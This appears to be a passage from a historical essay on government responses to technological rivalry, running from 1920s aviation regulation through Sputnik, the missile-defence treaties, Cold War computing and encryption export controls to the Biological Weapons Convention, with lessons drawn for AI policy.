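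This was alarm about rivals, though it was mild. NACA began with twelve unpaid members and one employee. It opened its first laboratory in 1920 and tested wings, engines and propellers for civil and military aircraft. Manufacturers used its wing shapes in several Second World War fighters, including the P-51 Mustang. By 1958 NACA had 8,000 employees and a budget of $100 million a year, according to NASA's *110 Years Ago*.

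NACA also helped bring about regulation. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that NACA's advice to a presidential board in 1925 contributed to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the first federal law on civil flying. Airlines and manufacturers wanted the law. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes an industry with sceptical customers, no liability insurance and hardly any airports. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. He exaggerated, but federal licences for pilots and aircraft would help reassure passengers and insurers.

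The main dispute was over who should control aviation. General Billy Mitchell, a war hero, wanted an independent air force, and his allies in Congress wanted one department for all flying, civil and military. In 1925 Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect after the navy lost two aircraft, and President Calvin Coolidge had him court-martialled. Coolidge also asked Dwight Morrow, a banker and old friend, to chair a board on aviation. The board heard 99 witnesses in about a month. It advised keeping civil and military aviation apart and saw no need for an arms build-up, because it believed the United States was in no danger of air attack.

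Coolidge signed the Act on 20 May 1926, and the first rules followed on 31 December, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's history *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Aircraft flying between states or abroad needed licences, as did their pilots and mechanics, and anyone who failed to apply could be fined $500. The agency that made the rules also investigated accidents, including any that its own work might have helped to cause. This was a conflict of interest, like the Atomic Energy Commission's later, and the government eventually gave accident investigation to an independent body.

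That summer Congress also authorised a military expansion. The army had 229 modern aircraft and was to have 1,800 by 1932, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Development, 1919-1935*. Coolidge and Congress did not provide enough money, and then the Depression made the shortage worse. In April 1939, with war approaching in Europe, President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that authorised $300 million and 6,000 aircraft for the army. American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft by the end of the war.

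The safety rules had no visible effect on this build-up, which depended on funding. They addressed crashes and unqualified pilots, and did not require the army to give up anything. Aviation is therefore good evidence that a country can regulate a technology and arm itself with it at the same time, but much weaker evidence about rules that an industry or an army opposes.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Minutes of the National Security Council (1957) record that six days later Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told senior American officials that the launch was no surprise. His analysts had estimated a year earlier that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite any time after November 1957.

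Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, told the meeting that being first had never been a major American objective. The United States was developing a scientific satellite, Project Vanguard, on the condition that it did not interfere with military missiles. The army had its own rocket team but could not launch a satellite ahead of Vanguard, according to the National Archives.

Quarles even saw an advantage in Sputnik. The US government wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, so it wanted other countries to accept that satellites could pass over them. Sputnik had now flown over nearly every country on Earth, and none had protested. NASA's history of these weeks quotes him as saying that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

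Arthur Larson, who ran American information programmes abroad, asked hesitantly whether the United States should plan to make the next breakthrough first, perhaps by putting a person in orbit or reaching the Moon. President Dwight Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field of science. He told everyone present to defend the existing plan.

The public and Congress were much more alarmed than Eisenhower, whose reassurances made him look out of touch. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to America, and Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that August, but had none ready for use.

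On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, with a dog on board and a payload of 1,118 pounds. A Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in December. The army, which had by then received permission to try, put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

In October 1957, Congress was alarmed but the president, who knew more about Soviet missiles than most of his critics, was not. He could not explain his confidence without revealing secret intelligence, however, and in the following year he accepted much of what the critics wanted.

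### What followed within a year

The first new institution was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a military agency that the defence secretary created on 7 February 1958 to pursue risky ideas outside the army, navy and air force. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* lists its first tasks as space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. *ARPA Is Born*, published by the agency under its later name, DARPA, lists solid rocket fuel instead of test detection. ARPA did work on test detection, and its Vela satellites later helped to monitor the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, so military research made a limit on nuclear testing easier to verify.

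ARPA's control of space was brief. *Legislative Leadership Meeting, Supplementary Notes* (Minnich, 1958) records a White House meeting on 4 February 1958 at which Eisenhower and Republican leaders discussed whether a new space agency should be military or civilian. Eisenhower at first leaned towards the Pentagon, to avoid duplication. Vice President Richard Nixon thought a civilian agency would look better to the rest of the world.

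Eisenhower came to support the civilian plan. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October 1958 and absorbed NACA, while the Pentagon kept military space work. A 1975 study quoted by SpaceNews found that ARPA had already planned nearly all of NASA's programme for the 1960s by the autumn of 1958. With NASA running the civilian programme, ARPA had more room for other subjects and later funded much of the early research on computer networks.

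Sputnik also helped people whose plans had little to do with satellites. For years, bills for federal aid to schools had passed the Senate and failed in the House of Representatives, amid opposition from business and disputes over race and religion. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, tells the story in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). Soon after the launch, he wrote a memorandum urging his chairman to use the opportunity. He also invented the title "National Defense Education Act", which he recalled as "a horrible title" that nevertheless "worked".

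Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958. It paid for student loans, language and science teaching, and graduate fellowships, a thousand of them in the first year. Some of its supporters had wanted much the same thing before Sputnik, which is a reason to be cautious about counting a law as a response to alarm.

### The money and the Moon

The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* gives the following budgets, in millions of dollars at the prices of the time.

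| Fiscal year | NASA | Pentagon space programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 490 |
| 1961 | 964 | 814 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 1,550 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 1,574 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 1,664 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 2,013 |

NASA's budget grew nearly sixteenfold in six years and then fell, while the Pentagon's grew more slowly but was still rising in 1969. Most of NASA's increase went to Apollo, the Moon landing project. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. President John Kennedy asked his advisers whether any space project promised dramatic results and was one the United States could win, and in May he asked Congress to fund a landing by the end of the decade.

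Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 prices, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Spending peaked in 1966, when NASA received roughly 4.4% of the federal budget, according to an estimate in CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

Apollo had the money, priority and single goal of a crash programme, but a civilian agency ran it and its purpose was prestige. Kennedy told NASA's administrator in private in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and would not spend such sums except to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. In 1963 he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon with the Soviets. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. Alarm about a rival can evidently produce a very large state project that is not a weapon, at least when the rivals are competing for the admiration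 of other countries.

### The missile gap

Sputnik also led people to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel that Eisenhower had appointed, warned that American bombers might be almost defenceless against a missile attack by late 1959. Intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within a few years. Newspaper columnists and Democratic senators, including Stuart Symington and Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy repeated the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign.

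The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had found no large force of ICBMs, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights were secret.

In August 1960 an American satellite called Corona returned its first film from orbit. It had photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights combined. As more film came back over the next year, American intelligence lowered its estimates of the Soviet missile force. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union, whose force American intelligence put at between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers by September 1961. Even that estimate was probably too high.

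The United States kept building missiles anyway. In early 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. On 22 November 1963 he told an audience in Texas that in three years the defence budget had risen by more than 20% and planned purchases of Minuteman by more than 75%. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

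The false alarm was only part of the reason. The military services had wanted large missile forces before Sputnik, and it was hard for a president who had promised more military strength to ask for less. But President Lyndon Johnson thought the error had been expensive. In 1967 he said, "We were building things we didn't need to build," and credited satellite photography with correcting the error.

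The American build-up also affected the Soviet Union. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for Soviet inferiority. If so, mistaken fears of a Soviet lead had helped to produce the American lead that alarmed Moscow.

### The Outer Space Treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep some weapons out of space. They first made a non-binding promise in October 1963, when the United Nations General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In January 1967 they and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty, which made the promise legally binding. It took effect that October, ten years after Sputnik.

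Parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The treaty also forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies, though soldiers may go there for scientific work. No state may claim territory in space. Each government is responsible for its own activities in space and those of its companies.

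The treaty allows many military uses of space. It does not affect ICBMs, which pass through space on the way to their targets but do not go into orbit. Parties may put conventional weapons in orbit, develop weapons to destroy satellites, and use satellites for spying, communications and guiding forces. The Soviet Union tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this did not break the treaty.

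The treaty also did not provide for inspecting satellites or rockets before launch. The United States could accept this partly because it had little use for nuclear weapons in orbit. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, costs more than a missile in a silo and is harder to control. The reconnaissance satellites that Eisenhower had wanted to protect in 1957 remained legal.

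### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Missile defence was a harder case because the United States and the Soviet Union were already building it. The Soviet Union had begun installing interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s. ARPA's largest programme in its first decade was missile defence research, and in 1967 the Johnson administration announced a limited system of nuclear-armed interceptors. People in several cities objected to having them nearby, and in 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites to missile fields. The Senate voted to continue the programme by a margin of one.

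The argument against missile defence is that it can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still destroy the attacker's cities, so the attack would be suicidal. Now suppose the attacker has a defence that can stop 90 missiles. It would be nearly useless against the full 1,000, but it would let only ten of the surviving 100 through. The victim would therefore want more missiles, or might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis.

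McNamara put the general argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Soviet officials had come closer to the American view by May 1972, when Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow.

The treaty allowed each country two sites, one near its capital and one near a field of ICBMs, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Neither country could build a defence of its whole territory, or develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each would use its own satellites and instruments to check on the other, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Checking this way was practical because missile defence needed very large radars, which took years to build. In the 1980s American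 satellites found a radar in Siberia that violated the treaty, as Moscow eventually admitted.

An agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both arsenals grew quickly during the 1970s. The United States spent about $6 billion on its one defensive site, in North Dakota, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational in 1975.

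On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space, and cost about $30 billion over the next ten years without producing a working defence system. Van Atta traces the initiative partly to the agency's return to missile defence research in the 1970s, which the treaty had allowed.

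In 1985 Reagan's officials claimed that the treaty permitted tests of space-based systems that used new physical principles. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional reading. At a summit in Iceland in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not agree to confine work on space defences to the laboratory for ten years, as Gorbachev wanted.

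In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty because he wanted defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Russia called the decision a mistake. The treaty ended in June 2002, after thirty years. The next day, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

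### Whether states gave up anything they wanted

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can agree on arms control only when they hardly need it. Much of the record on aircraft and space fits his view. States banned bombing from balloons when balloons were useless for it, and in 1907 the countries with the best airships refused to renew the ban. In the Outer Space Treaty, the superpowers gave up orbital bombs, which were worse than the missiles they already had. The United States soon closed the only missile-defense site it had built under the ABM Treaty. Neither treaty took away the long-range missiles that both sides valued most.

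Missile defence is the hardest case for this argument. Both governments had spent heavily on it, and both had powerful supporters who wanted to go further. When Reagan sought it again in the 1980s, the ABM Treaty helped Congress to hold back testing. What a state wants may also depend on its rival. A government may want a weapon only as insurance against the other side having it, in which case a treaty that both sides can verify lets them save the money. Gray is probably right that governments seldom sign away a weapon they expect to be decisive, but treaties can still stop many weapons that they would have built out of caution.

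An agreement made while a weapon is unattractive can also matter later, if it lasts. Because of Crozier's five-year limit, the balloon ban expired just as airships became useful. The Outer Space Treaty has no expiry date, although a party can leave on a year's notice. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon to attack other satellites. Russia denied it, and in April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

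## What did governments do about computers, networks and encryption?

Computing, like rocketry, started with military money. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer whose first job, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The government supplied roughly three quarters of American funding for computing until about 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). No arms control treaty has ever limited computers, and most of the limits that governments did impose were on selling computers and software abroad.

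### SAGE and the computer industry

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 started the American argument over the hydrogen bomb and led to the largest computing project of its time. Because Soviet bombers might soon be able to carry atomic bombs across the Arctic, the US government asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to design an air defence system for North America, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE).

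Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to computers in more than twenty centres. Each computer combined the readings into one picture of the sky. Operators selected an aircraft by pointing a light gun at the screen, and the computer worked out which fighters or missiles could best intercept it.

MIT already had a suitable machine, Whirlwind, which its engineers had begun in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the navy. Its expected cost had more than tripled by 1947, and the navy planned to cut its yearly funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951, but the project survived because it was useful for air defence. Like the education bill that passed after Sputnik, Whirlwind was an existing project that an alarm made much easier to justify.

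SAGE cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars, according to the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). Even after adjusting for inflation, that was more than the Manhattan Project cost. IBM built SAGE's 250-ton computers, and by IBM's own account the project brought in 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Noble's *IBM Research Center* says, more cautiously, that over the whole of the 1950s more than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing came from the air force, mostly for SAGE. IBM applied what it learned from SAGE to its commercial machines and to Sabre, an early computerised airline reservation system.

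SAGE became fully operational in 1963. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that by then the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, which SAGE could not stop. The alarm of 1949 was reasonable, but the system took so long to build that its most lasting effect was on the American computer industry.

### ARPA's computing office and the internet

In 1962 ARPA, the military research agency created after Sputnik, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to open its Information Processing Techniques Office. Licklider thought computers should help people think as well as calculate. He and his successors paid for research on time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and on graphics and AI. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* quotes two historians as saying that the early directors wanted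 "a contribution to the country which included a contribution to the military". This military research went on for two decades without a sense of emergency.

In 1969 the office's contractors connected the first computers of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The government later gave up much of its control. The National Science Foundation ran the main American network in the 1980s. According to Vermeer, it encouraged its regional networks to find commercial customers and handed the infrastructure to private companies in 1995. Engineers set the technical standards in open discussion, and they refused when the US government asked them to change the standards to make lawful surveillance easier.

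Vermeer thinks the internet may be the best example of governance led by the private sector, but he also sees a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma. The risks of a new technology are hard to see while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. In the 1970s, when the network's basic design could still be changed easily, few officials had any reason to fear a network that connected researchers, so there was little alarm of either kind.

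### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

The closest earlier case to today's alarm about AI began in Japan in 1982, when the industry ministry launched its Fifth Generation Computer Project. It aimed to build machines that could reason by drawing conclusions from stored facts and rules. They would have many processors working at once, whereas ordinary computers mostly followed one instruction after another. The project was civilian. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, Japan wanted to do pioneering work and contribute to the rest of the world. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

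In Washington it looked like an attack on an industry the United States had always led. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to dominate AI. The history *Strategic Computing* (Roland with Shiman, 2002) recounts that other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Congress believed him. In April 1983 a senior congressional staff member told Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA (ARPA's name since 1972), that Japan would do to computers what it had done to cars. Cooper wanted $50 million to start a machine intelligence programme, and the staff member told him to spend substantially more.

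Cooper did not share the alarm. He and Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, had visited Japan and decided that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper used the fear anyway, later admitting, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." President Ronald Reagan signed the funding for the Strategic Computing Initiative into law on 8 December 1983.

Japan was only part of the reason. Roland also credits Reagan's defence build-up, which made money available, and Kahn's belief that advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready to be combined.

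### Three demonstrations

Kahn wanted to support research broadly and see what became possible. Cooper thought generals and politicians would pay only for things they could picture, so he promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force a "Pilot's Associate" to advise fighter pilots, and the navy a system to help plan battles.

The Pilot's Associate came fairly close. It combined five expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn up with the help of specialists. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and replanned a mission in a simulated cockpit, but the computers took three hours to process 30 minutes of flight. DARPA then told the air force to turn the system into a finished product for an existing aircraft. The engineers switched to less risky technology, and no such system had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

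DARPA cancelled the army's vehicle because vision software could not reliably turn camera data into a picture of what lay ahead. The navy did better, and by the late 1980s it was using two expert systems extensively for planning. A tool for organising military transport, added to the programme later, helped move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some people said this tool alone justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Work on speech recognition also met or exceeded its goals.

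DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993. That was more than its computing office had spent in its first twenty years, but only about a thirtieth of the cost of Reagan's missile defence research over a similar period. It was not a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

The cuts began in 1986, when Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. Reagan protected missile defence, so other military research lost more. Officials had hoped to spend $40 million on new computer designs that year and got $24 million. The software was also disappointing, because an expert system could do well on one narrow problem but nobody could build a general version that worked across many. DARPA moved its effort to very fast computers for science and stopped publishing annual reports on the programme after 1988. It let the programme end quietly in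 June 1993, and Congress never asked what had happened to machine intelligence.

### Early fears of autonomous weapons

Some computer scientists had a different fear, that AI itself was hazardous, and they raised it forty years before most governments did. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of an online discussion of nuclear war, objected that the army's driverless vehicle could become a robot tank. Its members asked who would decide what the tank fired at, and how a computer would recognise women and children. They thought AI was unreliable and that it would be reckless to let it control nuclear weapons.

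According to Roland, CPSR's protest raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, because officers saw the same fighting machines in the plans that CPSR did and liked them.

Congress set one limit, on missile defence. Shooting down missiles soon after launch might leave only a minute or two for a decision, and at a hearing Senator Joseph Biden and a colleague pressed Cooper on whether a president could realistically be consulted. In December 1987 Congress legally barred the Pentagon from planning or funding a system that could fire on missiles in that phase without a human decision, though nobody could yet build one.

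### Alvey, and the end of the Japanese threat

Britain also responded to Japan by starting the Alvey Programme in 1983, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom engineer whose committee had proposed it. It was to cost about £350 million over five years. The government paid £200 million of this, mostly through the industry ministry and the research council, and about a fifth of the government's share came from the defence ministry. Companies paid half the cost of their own work and had to collaborate with one another or with universities. The money went to chips, software engineering, expert systems and better ways for people to use computers.

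Alvey got rival companies and universities to work together, which was new for Britain, but it did not make the British computer industry competitive. The government declined to fund a successor on the same scale. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a participant in the programme.

By 1992 it was clear that Japan had not taken the lead in AI. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," said Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the Fifth Generation project, in a *New York Times* story that San José State University reproduces. By then, critics said he had missed his goals. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project was always meant as basic research for the world's benefit, not to improve competitiveness. They may be right about the ministry's intentions, but Congress had responded to what it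 saw as a threat.

The American response did not depend much on whether Japan succeeded. DARPA's cuts began six years before the Japanese project ended, and had more to do with the deficit and disappointing software than with Japan. Congress was also still worried about Japan, whose companies had taken most of the market for memory chips and now made excellent supercomputers. In 1991 Congress passed the High Performance Computing Act, and in his budget for the following year the president requested $638 million for fast computers, networks and related research across the government. As after the missile gap, spending continued when the original fear turned out to be wrong, but this time much of it moved to a different technology.

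### Export controls on computers

Governments began restricting computer sales early in the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on a list of restricted goods, and one member could block another's sale. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) cite the "woeful" state of Soviet technology when the bloc collapsed as evidence that CoCom worked. CoCom probably held Soviet technology back, but central planning also did harm, and from the late 1960s the bloc put much of its effort into copying IBM machines.

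In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. Members of Congress were describing Japan as a threat at the time, so a government can evidently treat a country as a rival in one market and still work with it to deny technology to others.

In the 1990s American officials judged which computers were too dangerous to export freely by how many millions of operations per second each could in theory perform (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a threshold. From 1996 the threshold depended on the destination. Close allies faced no limit, countries such as China and Russia faced a low one, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

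| Year | Licence threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 2000 | 12,300 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 these figures are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Until 2000 military buyers there faced a lower limit.

On average the threshold doubled about once a year, because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. A new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold. If officials had not raised the threshold, they would have had to license foreign sales of ordinary office computers. But raising it let rivals buy machines that had recently counted as supercomputers. If the fastest machines double in speed every year and officials keep the threshold at one sixteenth of their speed, foreign buyers can freely get what the leaders had four years earlier. A threshold that rises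 this way can only keep rivals a few years behind, and the same is true of today's controls on AI chips.

Buyers could also link several permitted machines together. In 2002 the US State Department argued that such clusters had made control ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis had found that they could not match a single powerful computer.

Industry had strong reasons to call the controls hopeless. In 2001 a coalition of computer companies asked for a higher threshold, and President George W. Bush's administration justified raising it by predicting that ten manufacturers would soon sell machines at the new level. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that only one of the ten was making such a machine and that officials had relied on what industry told them. It also found the legally required assessment of military uses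 inadequate. The threshold did have to rise, but officials sometimes raised it earlier than necessary.

Enforcement had gaps too. In the 1990s Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Chinese military institute got a computer from Sun Microsystems. By early 2002 American officials were overdue on about 700 checks of where exported computers had gone, though some of those machines were no longer advanced enough to matter. CoCom closed in 1994, and members of its voluntary successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, could not veto each other's sales.

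### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s governments did almost all the serious work on it. Then businesses began to need secure computers, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would lose the ability to read many of them.

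According to Vermeer, the NSA tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. After a warning that an academic conference might break arms export rules, the press accused the agency of harassing scientists and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA tried talking to academics instead, and they agreed to let it review some research in advance, within limits. The arrangement worked for a time.

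The government also classified strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but by the early 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, so a computer that tries a million a second will find the right one within 13 days. With 56 bits, the same computer could need about 2,300 years. The limit therefore let governments, and soon almost anyone with enough computers, read what foreign customers encrypted.

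In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it to strongly encrypt telephone calls, but each chip had a key that the government could recover. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key, and police with legal authority to wiretap a call could request both halves. Using the chip would be voluntary, though officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard.

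The companies doubted that foreigners would buy telephones that the US government could tap. Civil liberties groups objected to giving the government a key to everyone's conversations, and CPSR, which had opposed Strategic Computing, collected tens of thousands of signatures. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Hardly anyone bought the chip. The administration then offered to let companies export products with stronger encryption if they built in a way to recover keys, but most of the industry resisted that too.

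Meanwhile the export limit was becoming hard to defend. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using computers at his work. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

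A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the export controls, and a panel of appeal judges had ruled that restricting the publication of encryption code violated free speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the administration was already giving way. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single review.

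Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but not to the determined users who worried the NSA most. They also cost American companies sales and damaged trust in the agency. The weak export mode, meant to expose foreigners' messages, made Americans less secure too, because some software kept it for years and researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still exploit it.

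### Why there was so little safety regulation

Computers caused accidents, but usually as part of a product or system that already had a regulator. Between 1985 and 1987, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, made the manufacturer correct the machine. Aviation officials likewise approved the software in aircraft. Because each dangerous use had its own agency, there was little demand for an agency to regulate computing as a whole.

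A government could treat even a frightening computer failure as an engineering problem. In November 1979 a training exercise on an American warning computer looked to commanders like a large Soviet missile attack, and the next June a faulty chip caused more false warnings. In response, the air force built a separate facility to test its software. People had caught the errors in time, and nobody suggested giving up computers meant to warn of a real attack.

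A treaty limiting military computing would have been hard to verify. Satellites could photograph missile silos and large radars, but not software, and a computer used to design warheads might be the same model as one used to forecast the weather. The United States also led in computing and could hope to stay ahead by denying computers to the Soviet Union. Export controls needed only the cooperation of allies, whereas a treaty would have limited American forces too. But the controls worked better for large machines than for code. The United States still controlled exports of powerful computers in 2006, six years after it had dropped most of its limits on encryption.

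The people who feared AI itself also struggled to make their case because AI did not work very well. Roland notes that concern about Strategic Computing faded over time, and the programme never produced the autonomous weapons that CPSR had warned about. In 1993 nobody could cite a person harmed by an autonomous tank, whereas campaigners against nuclear tests had been able to cite the radioactive ash that fell on a fishing boat.

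## When have governments given up a weapon or restrained research?

The nuclear treaties of the 1960s left the superpowers' main arsenals intact. President Richard Nixon went further with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give them up, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, and he asked for nothing in return. Governments have since accepted limits on genetic engineering, chemical weapons and lasers that blind. These cases are the strongest evidence that alarm can lead to restraint, though each has complications.

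### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, but by the late 1960s they had become an embarrassment, partly because the public did not distinguish them from chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah after a nerve gas test, and other governments criticised the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In a letter listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the American ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the question remained unsettled.

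The resulting order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dropped the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and treated the two separately. The United States kept its chemical weapons as a deterrent and promised only that it would not use them first, but it gave up biological weapons completely, even for retaliation.

Officials had several military reasons for giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather, spoil in storage and may infect the attacker's own side. If an enemy used them, the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

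Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, added that the danger of other countries developing germ weapons was a reason for restraint. He argued that they might one day kill as many people as a nuclear bomb at a fraction of the cost. A country that already had nuclear bombs would therefore lose most if its own research showed poorer countries how to make germ weapons.

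But the weapons had some military value. Trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, and the military chiefs wanted to keep an offensive programme.

The Stag Hunt numbers from the discussion of the security dilemma help explain why Nixon did not need a promise from Moscow. If nuclear weapons protect a country that has no germ weapons, holding back while the rival arms is about as good as an arms race, so its value rises from 0 to 2. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and arming is still worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 0.

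### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had also ended its programme and wanted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971 (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final wording, and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection.

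Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

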